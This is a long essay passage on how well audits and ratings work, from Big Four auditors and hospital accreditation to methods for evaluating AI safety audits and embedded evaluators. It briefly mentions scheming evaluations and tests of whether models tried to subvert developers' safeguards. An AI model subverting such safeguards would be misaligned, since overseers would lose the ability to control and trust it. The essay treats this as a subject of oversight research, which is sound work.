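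The regression overstates the auditor's effect because it assumes that quality rises in a straight line with market value. In the simulation, quality rises with the cube root of market value, so a company worth $1 billion should score about 2.35 points more than one worth $10 million. A few very large companies flatten the fitted line, which puts the difference at only 0.05 points. Since the $1 billion company is much more likely to have a Big Four auditor, the regression attributes most of the remaining difference to the auditor.

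Matching is an alternative that doesn't assume a linear relationship between size and quality. The researcher estimates each company's chance of having a Big Four auditor from its size and other characteristics, pairs each company that lacks one with a Big Four client that has about the same estimated chance, and discards the rest. In the simulation, this cuts the false advantage from 2.33 to 0.24. The remainder is still statistically significant, partly because some pairs are poorly matched, such as a company worth $3.5 million paired with one worth $12 million.

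### What happened when researchers matched real companies

In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang applied matching to real companies, using three signs of audit quality. The main one was unexplained accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that hasn't shown up as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Managers have some discretion over them, so accruals that are unusually large or small for a company's sales growth and equipment may mean managers are adjusting profits. The other two signs were the return investors seem to demand from the company (its cost of equity capital) and the accuracy of analysts' profit forecasts.

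The table gives estimates of the advantage of having a Big Four auditor, with 95% intervals, from *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle* (Cready, 2020). The first column of estimates already includes ordinary regression controls for size and other characteristics.

| Sign of audit quality | All companies | Matched companies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower unexplained accruals (% of assets) | 1.79 (1.38 to 2.20) | 0.18 (−0.30 to 0.66) | 90% |
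| Lower cost of equity capital (percentage points) | 0.37 (0.03 to 0.71) | 0.21 (−0.20 to 0.62) | 43% |
| More accurate profit forecasts | 0.0042 (0.0007 to 0.0077) | 0.0031 (−0.0009 to 0.0070) | 26% |

The three advantages were significant among all companies, but none remained significant among the matched ones. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang concluded that the Big Four's apparent superiority largely reflects their clients' characteristics, especially size, but cautioned that the study hadn't settled the question.

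Cready objects that a real effect can miss significance when there is too little data, and matching cut the samples to between a third and a ninth of their full size. If Big Four auditors lower the cost of capital by 0.30 percentage points, as an earlier study estimated, the matched sample had only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. For accruals, the chance was 12%, based on an earlier estimate that the effect is 0.2% of assets.

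A result that goes from significant to not significant after matching hasn't necessarily changed by a significant amount. The cost-of-capital estimate fell by 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.53 points either way, so matching may have made no real difference or even raised the estimate.

This objection is much weaker for accruals, where the fall is about five times its standard error, as Cready acknowledges. Cready replies that the 1.79% estimate was unusually high, since the earlier study had found only 0.2%, about the same as the matched estimate of 0.18%. That supports the earlier study's regression, but if the real advantage is only 0.2% of assets, it may be too small to matter.

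### Why the two sides disagree

In *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect*, DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) argued that the 2011 result depended on how its researchers matched companies. Matching involves many decisions, such as which characteristics to include, whether to allow for curved relationships, how similar two companies must be to count as a pair, and whether one company can appear in several pairs. They drew combinations of these choices at random and kept those that produced well-balanced groups. Most of these combinations supported a Big N advantage on most of their measures.

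The two teams also measured quality differently. DeFond and his co-authors dropped the cost of capital and forecast accuracy as poor measures of audit quality. They added accruals that inflate profits, restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) and going-concern opinions, which are auditors' warnings that a client might not survive. These are closer to an auditor's work than the cost of capital, which is the return investors require and depends on many things auditors don't control.

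But the teams disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both had evidence that better control for client characteristics removes most of the advantage in accruals, and they were arguing about whether the rest is real and large enough to matter. Returning to client size in *Comment and Response*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and colleagues pointed out, as Cready quotes them, that matching reduced the accruals advantage by 61% to 83% in their critics' own replication. The critics replied that an advantage of 0.3% to 0.5% of assets is already big enough to matter.

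For a company with $100 million in assets, the critics' threshold is $300,000 to $500,000 of unexplained accruals. The matched estimate from 2011 is $180,000, but its interval runs from $300,000 opposite to the expected direction to $660,000 in the expected direction, so it can't rule out either position. The approximate replication in *Matching* is closer to the critics' position. Its estimate falls from $1.6 million among all companies to $700,000 among matched ones, which is still significant.

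Matching may have lowered the estimate by controlling better for size, by changing the sample, or both. It discards most of the largest companies, which nearly all have Big Four auditors, and many of the smallest, which mostly don't. If Big Four auditors make more difference to the largest companies than to medium-sized ones, the estimate would fall even if the original regression had controlled for size perfectly.

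Hidden selection may also be worst among the companies that remain after matching. Very large companies have little choice but to hire a Big Four firm, and very small ones can't sensibly afford one. As Cready notes, matching keeps the companies in the middle, which are free to choose. Among those, picking a demanding auditor may be strongly related to how honest the managers are, which no measure of size would capture.

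### Accounts before the auditor arrives

Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality*, could detect this kind of selection because they obtained confidential records from the Chinese Institute of CPAs. Researchers normally see only audited accounts, but these records let them also measure the quality of companies' earnings figures before the audit.

Chen and colleagues first reproduced the usual finding that Big Four clients have less earnings management and fewer restatements. But those clients' figures were already better before the auditors started work. After controlling for this, they found no significant difference between Big Four clients and other firms' clients. Big Four auditors were also less likely than others to make adjustments that lowered a client's reported profit. The adjustments that smaller firms proposed improved their clients' accounts,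 while the results for the Big Four were mixed.

This is strong evidence that the Big Four's advantage in China comes mostly from their clients, but it could understate the auditors' effect. A company that knows a strict auditor is coming may tidy up its figures in advance. Controlling for those figures would then remove part of the audit's effect. Accounts from before the company hired its auditor would be a better control.

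*Does Size Still Matter* (Zhang and Huang, 2025), a more recent replication, also found no significant link between audit firm size and audit quality in China. Cready's warning against reading "not significant" as "no effect" applies here too.

Every company in these studies had an audit, so the dispute is about what a more prestigious auditor adds. Even if the Big Four add nothing over their smaller rivals, auditing itself could still be very useful.

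### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals present the same difficulty. To receive payments from Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must either pay a private organisation to accredit it or be inspected by a state agency. About three quarters choose private accreditation, and The Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014. The study adjusted for patients' age, sex, illnesses and eligibility for poverty assistance, and for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and location. It compared hospitals within the same region.

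| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | No (p = 0.03) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes |

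The benefit of accreditation for mortality, if any, is small and uncertain. That is a fairer reading than Lam and colleagues' conclusion that there is no meaningful association. They had four main outcomes, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by four, and the result for medical deaths narrowly missed the stricter cut-off. The estimated difference is still one death in every 250 medical patients, which most patients would think worth having, and the interval runs from one in 1,000 to one in 125.

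Selection probably makes accreditation look better than it is. Ashish Jha, one of Lam's co-authors, told reporters that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board, 2018). Size, ownership and teaching status are only rough proxies for wealth, so some of the effect of wealth could remain in the results. If wealth explains part of the accredited hospitals' already small advantage, accreditation itself may add even less than the table suggests.

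The comparison between accredited and state-inspected hospitals is mostly about small hospitals. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and only four had 400 or more, compared with 446 of the accredited ones. No major teaching hospital relied on state inspection. The two groups overlap well among small hospitals, with 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected. For large hospitals, the adjustment relies mostly on guesses about what an unaccredited one would look like.

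Both groups of hospitals were also inspected. State agencies made unannounced visits every year, whereas The Joint Commission visited every 18 to 36 months and advised hospitals on how to prepare. The study therefore tests whether paid private accreditation works better than free public inspection.

The choice of private accreditor doesn't seem to matter much either. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared simple averages for The Joint Commission and one competitor, DNV, on 24 outcomes, without adjusting for hospital size. Only heart failure mortality differed significantly, in The Joint Commission's favour. Even if nothing differed, 24 independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 71% chance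 of producing at least one significant result.

### Did these studies use the right outcomes?

Pellegrini (2019), in a rebuttal to Lam and colleagues, argued that accreditation can't improve every aspect of care and that researchers should judge it on the outcomes it is designed to improve. This argument has some merit, since a check on infection control shouldn't be judged by how patients rate the noise at night.

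But the argument can also lead researchers to measure what the accreditor already checks. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) used process measures, which record whether staff followed recommended steps for common diseases. Most of the researchers worked for The Joint Commission, which also publishes such measures. Lam and colleagues describe the resulting advantage for accredited hospitals as marginal, and note that The Joint Commission emphasises and assesses many of the processes this kind of research examines. Good results on these measures therefore show that a hospital does what its accreditor asks, which may or may not help patients live longer.

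Schmaltz and colleagues improved on a simple comparison in one respect, by looking at how hospitals changed between 2004 and 2008 as well as how good they were in 2008. If accredited hospitals start out better and all hospitals improve at the same rate, comparing the changes doesn't count the gap as an effect of accreditation.

The wider literature is more favourable than Lam's study. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported positive effects, five reported no effect, and none was negative overall. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be less likely to publish null results. Several of the positive studies also tested something different. They found lower mortality in hospitals that complied well with the standards than in hospitals that complied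 badly.

Those results support the predictive claim more than the causal one. For example, Lam and colleagues cite a study of 31 Danish hospitals in which fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality than partially accredited ones. Another study they cite found that accreditation was not associated with faster improvement in care for stroke, heart failure or ulcers. An inspector's detailed findings may identify the worse hospitals even if the inspection does little to improve them. If so, a published grade is more useful than a certificate that nearly everyone holds.

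### The week the inspectors come

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) controls for size by comparing each hospital with itself. It covers 1,984 hospitals that The Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, and compares patients admitted in the week of the visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. A hospital's budget and number of beds stay the same from one week to the next, and the hospitals didn't know when the inspectors would arrive.

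Patients admitted during the inspection week were significantly less likely to die within 30 days. The number of admissions didn't change noticeably, so hospitals don't seem to have achieved this by turning people away. Mortality returned to its previous level after the inspectors left.

The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while someone was watching. This is a causal effect that wealth can't explain. But it is tiny over a full accreditation cycle of 18 to 36 months, because only one week in every 78 to 156 is better. A study of average mortality over a year, like Lam's, could not detect it.

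Barnett and colleagues could measure only the effect of the visit itself. If accreditation makes a hospital permanently safer, that benefit is present in all seven weeks, so comparing those weeks would not reveal it.

### Chance decides who gets inspected

Comparing an organisation with itself over time also helps in assessing voluntary certification. Suppose certified workplaces had 3 injuries per 100 workers before certification and 2.4 afterwards, while uncertified ones went from 5 to 4.5 over the same period. The final gap is 2.1 injuries per 100 workers, but it was already 2 at the start. Certification accounts for at most the remaining 0.1, and only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

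Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, and separated how safe workplaces were before certification from how much they improved afterwards. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries than others beforehand and also improved more afterwards. The standard therefore attracted safer workplaces, whereas TRUSTe's privacy seal attracted less trustworthy websites. However, managers may seek certification just when they have decided to take safety seriously, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

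California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random from among eligible workplaces in hazardous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared the workplaces it chose with similar eligible ones that it didn't. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the selection was random, neither size nor good management explains the difference. But these were government inspectors who could impose fines, so we can't tell from this study what a private auditor without such powers would achieve.

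The closest experiment on private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires some polluting factories to have their emissions audited by an outsider. Normally the factory chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to an arrangement in which they did not choose their auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a separate team remeasured the pollution at some of the factories to check the auditor's readings.

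Under the normal arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Both groups of factories had audits and were assigned at random, so the difference came from how the audits were organised. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The factories also had a reason to respond, since Gujarat has a regulator that can punish polluters.

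This result is the most relevant to AI so far, because developers covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories normally do.

### Star ratings and sustainability scores

Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme, awards new cars up to five stars. A car's weight is a confounder, much as a developer's resources are in AI. When two cars collide, the people in the heavier one are usually better protected, whatever its rating.

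Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in real Swedish collisions, controlling for car weight. Cars with more stars had fewer serious and fatal injuries, but no clear advantage for minor ones. So a rating can add information beyond weight, the obvious confounder, about the kind of harm it was designed to measure. It probably helps that Euro NCAP crash-tests particular models, which resembles the harm buyers want to avoid, instead of grading manufacturers' safety policies.

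Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies have done less well. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) found that the main agencies often disagree about the same company, largely because they measure the same thing in different ways. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel found that bigger companies get better scores, partly because they have the resources to supply data. These ratings may therefore measure a company's size and how much it discloses.

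The AI Safety Index looks more like an ESG rating than a crash test because so much of it rests on documents and disclosure. On the few companies they have in common, AI raters have agreed with one another more than ESG agencies do, but their ratings have also agreed with a capability leaderboard.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Checks seem to have added most when the organisation couldn't choose its examiner or the timing of the examination, when someone could verify the examiner's work, and when a bad result had consequences. Ratings added most when they tested something close to the harm itself. The examiner's prestige added much less, whether the examiner was a Big Four auditor or The Joint Commission. These patterns come from a handful of studies in very different settings, and no study varied all the features separately.

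AI has far fewer organisations to study. The replication in *Matching* had about 24,000 observations left after matching, each covering one company in one year, and accounting researchers still argue about results from samples of that kind. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index would provide only nine such observations a year. Matching them would also be nearly useless, because almost none has a counterpart of similar size that differs only in its auditor.

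AI products also change faster. A hospital that passes an inspection will have much the same wards and most of the same staff a year later, and The Joint Commission can wait up to three years before inspecting it again. An AI developer may release several models in that time. AI auditors would have to either judge something that lasts, such as how the developer decides what is safe to release, or repeat the audit much more often.

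Hospitals also produce outcomes that researchers can count. About one in ten of the medical patients in Lam and colleagues' study died within 30 days, so the study had a chance of detecting even a small difference between groups of hospitals. Car crashes are frequent too, and factory emissions are continuous. The worst harms from AI are too rare to count in this way, so we can learn little from even the best of these studies about whether an audit prevents a catastrophe.

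The Gujarat trial's check on its auditors is less affected by this problem, because the second team measured the same chimneys again and compared the two readings, without having to wait for anyone to fall ill. An outside team could check an AI auditor's findings in a similar way while the model is still in use.

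## What study could settle the question for AI?

The first obstacle is how few AI developers there are. A study needs about 86 independent developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 between a rating and an outcome. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and SaferAI has scored twelve.

Testing many models from each developer helps less than it seems. Two models from the same company share staff, training methods and safeguards, so the second result is partly predictable from the first. Suppose a study tests six models from each of nine developers, and outcomes for two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.6. The effective number of observations is:

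54 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.6) = 54 / 4 = 13.5

For a rating that gives every model from a developer the same score, the 54 models are worth 13 or 14 independent observations. Even a thousand models per developer would be worth no more than 15. The correlation could be lower than 0.6, but even at 0.23, the adjusted figure from Failure-First Research's data, the 54 models would be worth about 25 observations, still far short of 86.

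### Comparing the designs

Researchers can try to get around the small numbers by choosing a design that holds more things constant.

| Design | What it holds constant | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Match audited and unaudited developers | Capability and revenue, roughly | Hardly any suitable pairs exist |
| Follow a developer before and after its first audit | Lasting features of the developer | Everything else changes over the same period |
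| Compare developers whose legal duties start at different times | Trends that affect all developers equally | Most large developers start on the same date |
| Compare developers just above and below a revenue threshold | Nearly everything, if many companies are close to it | Few companies are close to it |
| Randomly choose which risk areas of a release to audit | Developer, capability and overall budget | Auditing one area can affect the others |

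Matching needs pairs of similar developers in which only one has been audited. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so none of them is a clean unaudited match for another. Nine companies also make at most four pairs. Even if the audited company were safer in all four, a simple count of wins would not be statistically significant, because chance alone produces four results in the same direction one time in eight. Significance would require six pairs, with the audited company safer in every one.

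A study that follows one developer over time doesn't need a comparison developer, but safeguards change quickly. If an audit had taken place during the six months in which AISI saw a fortyfold rise in the effort experts needed to get past safeguards, a before-and-after study would have attributed the whole increase to the audit. Developers may also hire auditors after an unusually bad year. Suppose a company that normally has five incidents a year has nine, hires an auditor, and then has five again. Incidents would probably have fallen without the audit.

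If audits became mandatory for different developers at different times, researchers could separate the effect of audits from trends shared by all developers, because those not yet required to have an audit would show what happens without one. The Illinois law gives little help, since its audits start on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. Those that start later will mostly be companies that have just grown past the threshold, and fast-growing companies are a poor comparison for established ones.

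A legislature could instead assign audit starting dates at random. If four of nine developers started a year before the other five, the difference between the groups at the end of that year would have to be at least about 2.2 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a larger effect than anyone should expect from an audit.

The Illinois revenue threshold would be hard to study, both because of the lack of companies near it and because California and New York use the same $500 million figure. A developer that crosses it takes on duties in all three states, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether the Illinois audit or the other duties had made the developer safer.

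### Randomising risk areas within a release

The most promising design compares different parts of the same release. It would work like this:

1. Before each release, the developer and the auditors agree on a list of risk areas, such as help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud.
2. The developer records how much staff time and computing power it plans to spend on each area. A separate measurement team estimates how much it currently costs to defeat the safeguards in each one.
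3. Someone independent of all of them draws lots to decide which areas get a deep outside audit.
4. The auditors examine those areas and report what they find. In the other areas, the developer's own staff do the same number of extra hours of testing. The developer fixes faults in both.
5. The measurement team, which doesn't know the result of the draw, tries again to defeat the safeguards in every area and records the cost.

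The audited and unaudited areas belong to the same model from the same company, so differences in wealth, capability or leadership can't explain a gap between them. The draw prevents the developer from sending auditors only to its best-protected areas. Because the developer's staff work as many hours as the auditors, the study measures what outsiders add rather than the effect of more testing.

Researchers should compare the natural logarithms of the costs. An effect of 0.5 then means that an attacker has to pay about 65% more, for example $6,600 instead of $4,000. Suppose that is the smallest effect worth knowing about, and that the difference between one audited and one unaudited area varies from release to release with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of releases needed is:

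(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 32

A correction for small samples raises this to 34. If four developers each had four suitable releases a year, the trial would take about two years.

The standard deviation of 1 is a guess, and a standard deviation of 2 would raise the requirement to about 126 releases. AISI found that safeguards against biological misuse were much stronger than those in some other areas, and such gaps make the comparison noisier. To reduce this noise, the measurement team should also test each area before the draw. If these earlier measurements have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them would roughly halve the number of releases needed.

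Auditing more areas per release would also reduce the number of releases needed. If the areas varied independently, using three audited and three unaudited areas per release would cut the variance of the average difference to a third, and the study would need about 11 releases instead of the original 32. But each release would then need three deep audits.

The results would apply most directly to the developers that took part, which would probably be those that already cooperate with outsiders. Data on thirty-two releases from four developers can show whether audits help those four, but not what an audit would do at a company that refuses to answer a survey.

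### How one area can affect another

When auditors find a fault in one area, the developer sometimes makes changes that improve other areas too. After one outside finding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, which could have improved protection in every area. Suppose an audit raises log cost by 0.8 in the audited areas and, through shared fixes, by 0.5 in the rest. The effect measured in the trial would be the difference, 0.3, which leaves out most of the benefit.

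Developers could also move safety staff into the areas that auditors are about to examine. If log cost then rose by 0.25 in those areas and fell by 0.25 elsewhere, the trial would show an effect of 0.5, even though the model was no safer overall.

Researchers could detect both problems by randomly choosing some releases to have no outside audit in any area. If the unaudited areas of partly audited releases did better than the same areas of these control releases, the benefits of audits would be spreading. If they did worse, developers would be moving effort away from the unaudited areas. This comparison would be less precise than the main one because it is between different releases. Records of staff time would show directly where the effort went.

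Benefits can also carry over from one release to the next because developers reuse safeguards. An area that auditors examined in March may still be stronger in September, when the draw leaves it out. Measuring every area again before each draw would keep these earlier gains from distorting the later comparison, but the trial would then underestimate how long the benefits last.

### Is it ethical to leave some areas unaudited?

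It is hard to justify leaving an area unaudited for a study if auditors might find a flaw there that could help someone build a weapon. The trial could exclude areas where a model is close to a developer's danger threshold and audit all of those fully. It could also use the draw to decide when each area is audited, rather than whether. Every area would then get an audit before release, but the measurement team would test them all when only half had been audited.

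The measurement team also offers some protection, because it examines every area before release. It should report any serious fault as soon as it has recorded its result, and the developer should fix the fault before releasing the model. The unaudited areas might therefore get more outside scrutiny than they do now.

Qualified auditors are scarce, so some areas will go without a deep audit whether or not anyone runs a trial. Randomly assigning the available auditors to areas is at least as fair as letting the developer choose, and it also produces evidence about whether audits add value.

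### Planted flaws

The trial would test work on models, but it couldn't test a company-wide audit in the same way, because a company has only one board and one set of procedures. Planting flaws could test both. A few people at the developer would put known faults into an isolated copy of a system or its records, without telling the company's testers or the auditors. For example, they might switch off part of the monitoring, or date a safety approval after the release it was supposed to authorise.

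Suppose a study uses 20 planted flaws. The developer's own staff find 12, and the auditors add 5 of the 8 that the staff missed. The 95% confidence interval for the auditors' success rate on missed flaws would run from about 24% to 91%. If the true rate is about half, measuring it to within 10 percentage points would require 96 missed flaws, or about 240 planted flaws if staff still miss 40%. A developer could accumulate that many over several audits.

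The auditors should also receive some copies with nothing planted in them, because a team that reports faults in every copy would catch every planted flaw. AI testing often lacks this kind of comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI criticised many scheming tests for having no hypotheses or control conditions.

A test that uses planted flaws may underrate auditors who are good at finding problems nobody at the company has imagined, because people can plant only the flaws they think of. The test is better at exposing a careless audit than at measuring the full value of an excellent one.

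### Would a second auditor agree?

Another fairly cheap check is to have a second team repeat the task with the same evidence, without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams' grades correlate at only 0.5, random disagreement will weaken the grades' correlation with any outcome. A true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.42 × √0.5, or about 0.30.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. This shows that even competitors can arrange outside tests, but each company used its own methods, so it was not a repeat audit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an exact repeat requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and that models can answer the same prompt differently. Even so, an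 assessor could repeat just the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a partial example, because METR examined a case that the company had already made. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

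METR also judged that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some evidence that assessors with deep access learn things that raters can't learn from public documents. No second outside team has yet repeated METR's work, so we don't know how much another assessor would agree with its judgement.

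Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could organise such repeats. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good audits are.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Raters could test the predictive claim without access to developers by publishing forecasts before the outcomes are known. For each new model, a rater would state the chance that an independent team will defeat the model's safeguards within three months for less than, say, $1,000. A second forecaster would answer the same question using only the developer's capability and resources.

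The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Suppose the team defeats one model's safeguards with little effort but not another's. A rater who put the chances of this at 90% for the first model and 20% for the second scores (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025. A forecaster who said 60% and 40% scores 0.16.

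Registration also stops analysts from choosing the comparison after they see the results. The Future of Life Institute's grades seemed to add nothing to a forecast of FAR.AI's results when the forecast used capability scores from before June, but they looked useful when it used scores from July. A registered study would have to name the capability measure and its date in advance.

The study would be slow, though. In the invented example at the start, where the rating was useful, the safer of two equally rich developers had the better rating 61% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance would take about 160 independent pairs of developers. Raters lose little by starting now, and even a short record could show that a rater's forecasts are badly wrong.

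The claim that ratings improve decisions is easier to test, because researchers can randomise buyers instead of developers. They could ask buyers to choose between two AI systems, showing everyone the capability scores and the developers' revenue but showing only half of them the rating. If the rating raised the share who chose the safer system from 50% to 65%, about 340 buyers would be enough to detect the difference. The study should use many different pairs of systems, because with only a few, the result would depend mostly on whether the rating happened to be right about those systems.

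### What would have to be published

All of these studies need better records. At a minimum:

- **Developers** would publish the dates and versions of their releases, their safety staff time and computing power by risk area (in broad bands if necessary), and the number of faults their own staff found before outsiders reported any. They would also publish incident counts, including zeros, with the amount of testing and use behind them.
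- **Auditors** would publish who chose the scope, how many hours they worked, what they could see, who paid, and how many faults they found at each level of severity. They would record which faults the developer fixed, and confirm the fixes.
- **Regulators** would keep a public register of every audit at the time it is commissioned, so that outsiders can see which ones never led to a report. They would also publish when each developer's duties begin.

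Much of this consists of counts and dates, which reveal less than a description of a weakness would. Anthropic has shown that a company can share some usage data. It let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude, with privacy protections in place, and released the combined data from each project. Similar data from every developer would provide the denominators needed to turn incident counts into rates.

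### Do the embedded evaluators provide it?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Such "embedded" evaluators could see many of the records on the list, including those on training and staff decisions.

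Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need approval to publish, which allows the selective publication that makes audited developers look safer than they are.

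Even METR's stronger rights may not give other researchers enough to work with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which every auditor should copy. (McCandlish says this assessment began before the embedded-evaluator pledge and is separate from it.)

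OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use.

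Stating the claims in advance is an improvement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

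How to fund evaluators is less settled than how to give them access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled funding system. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although critics question its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

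None of these arrangements appears to include an unaudited comparison, and the evaluators are mostly answering different questions at different companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest to providing comparable data, because it assessed four developers over the same month. Such comparisons could become harder under a rule being discussed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. To protect trade secrets, the rule would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule evidently doesn't apply to whole organisations, but if it applied to individual staff, no single team could examine two developers side by side.
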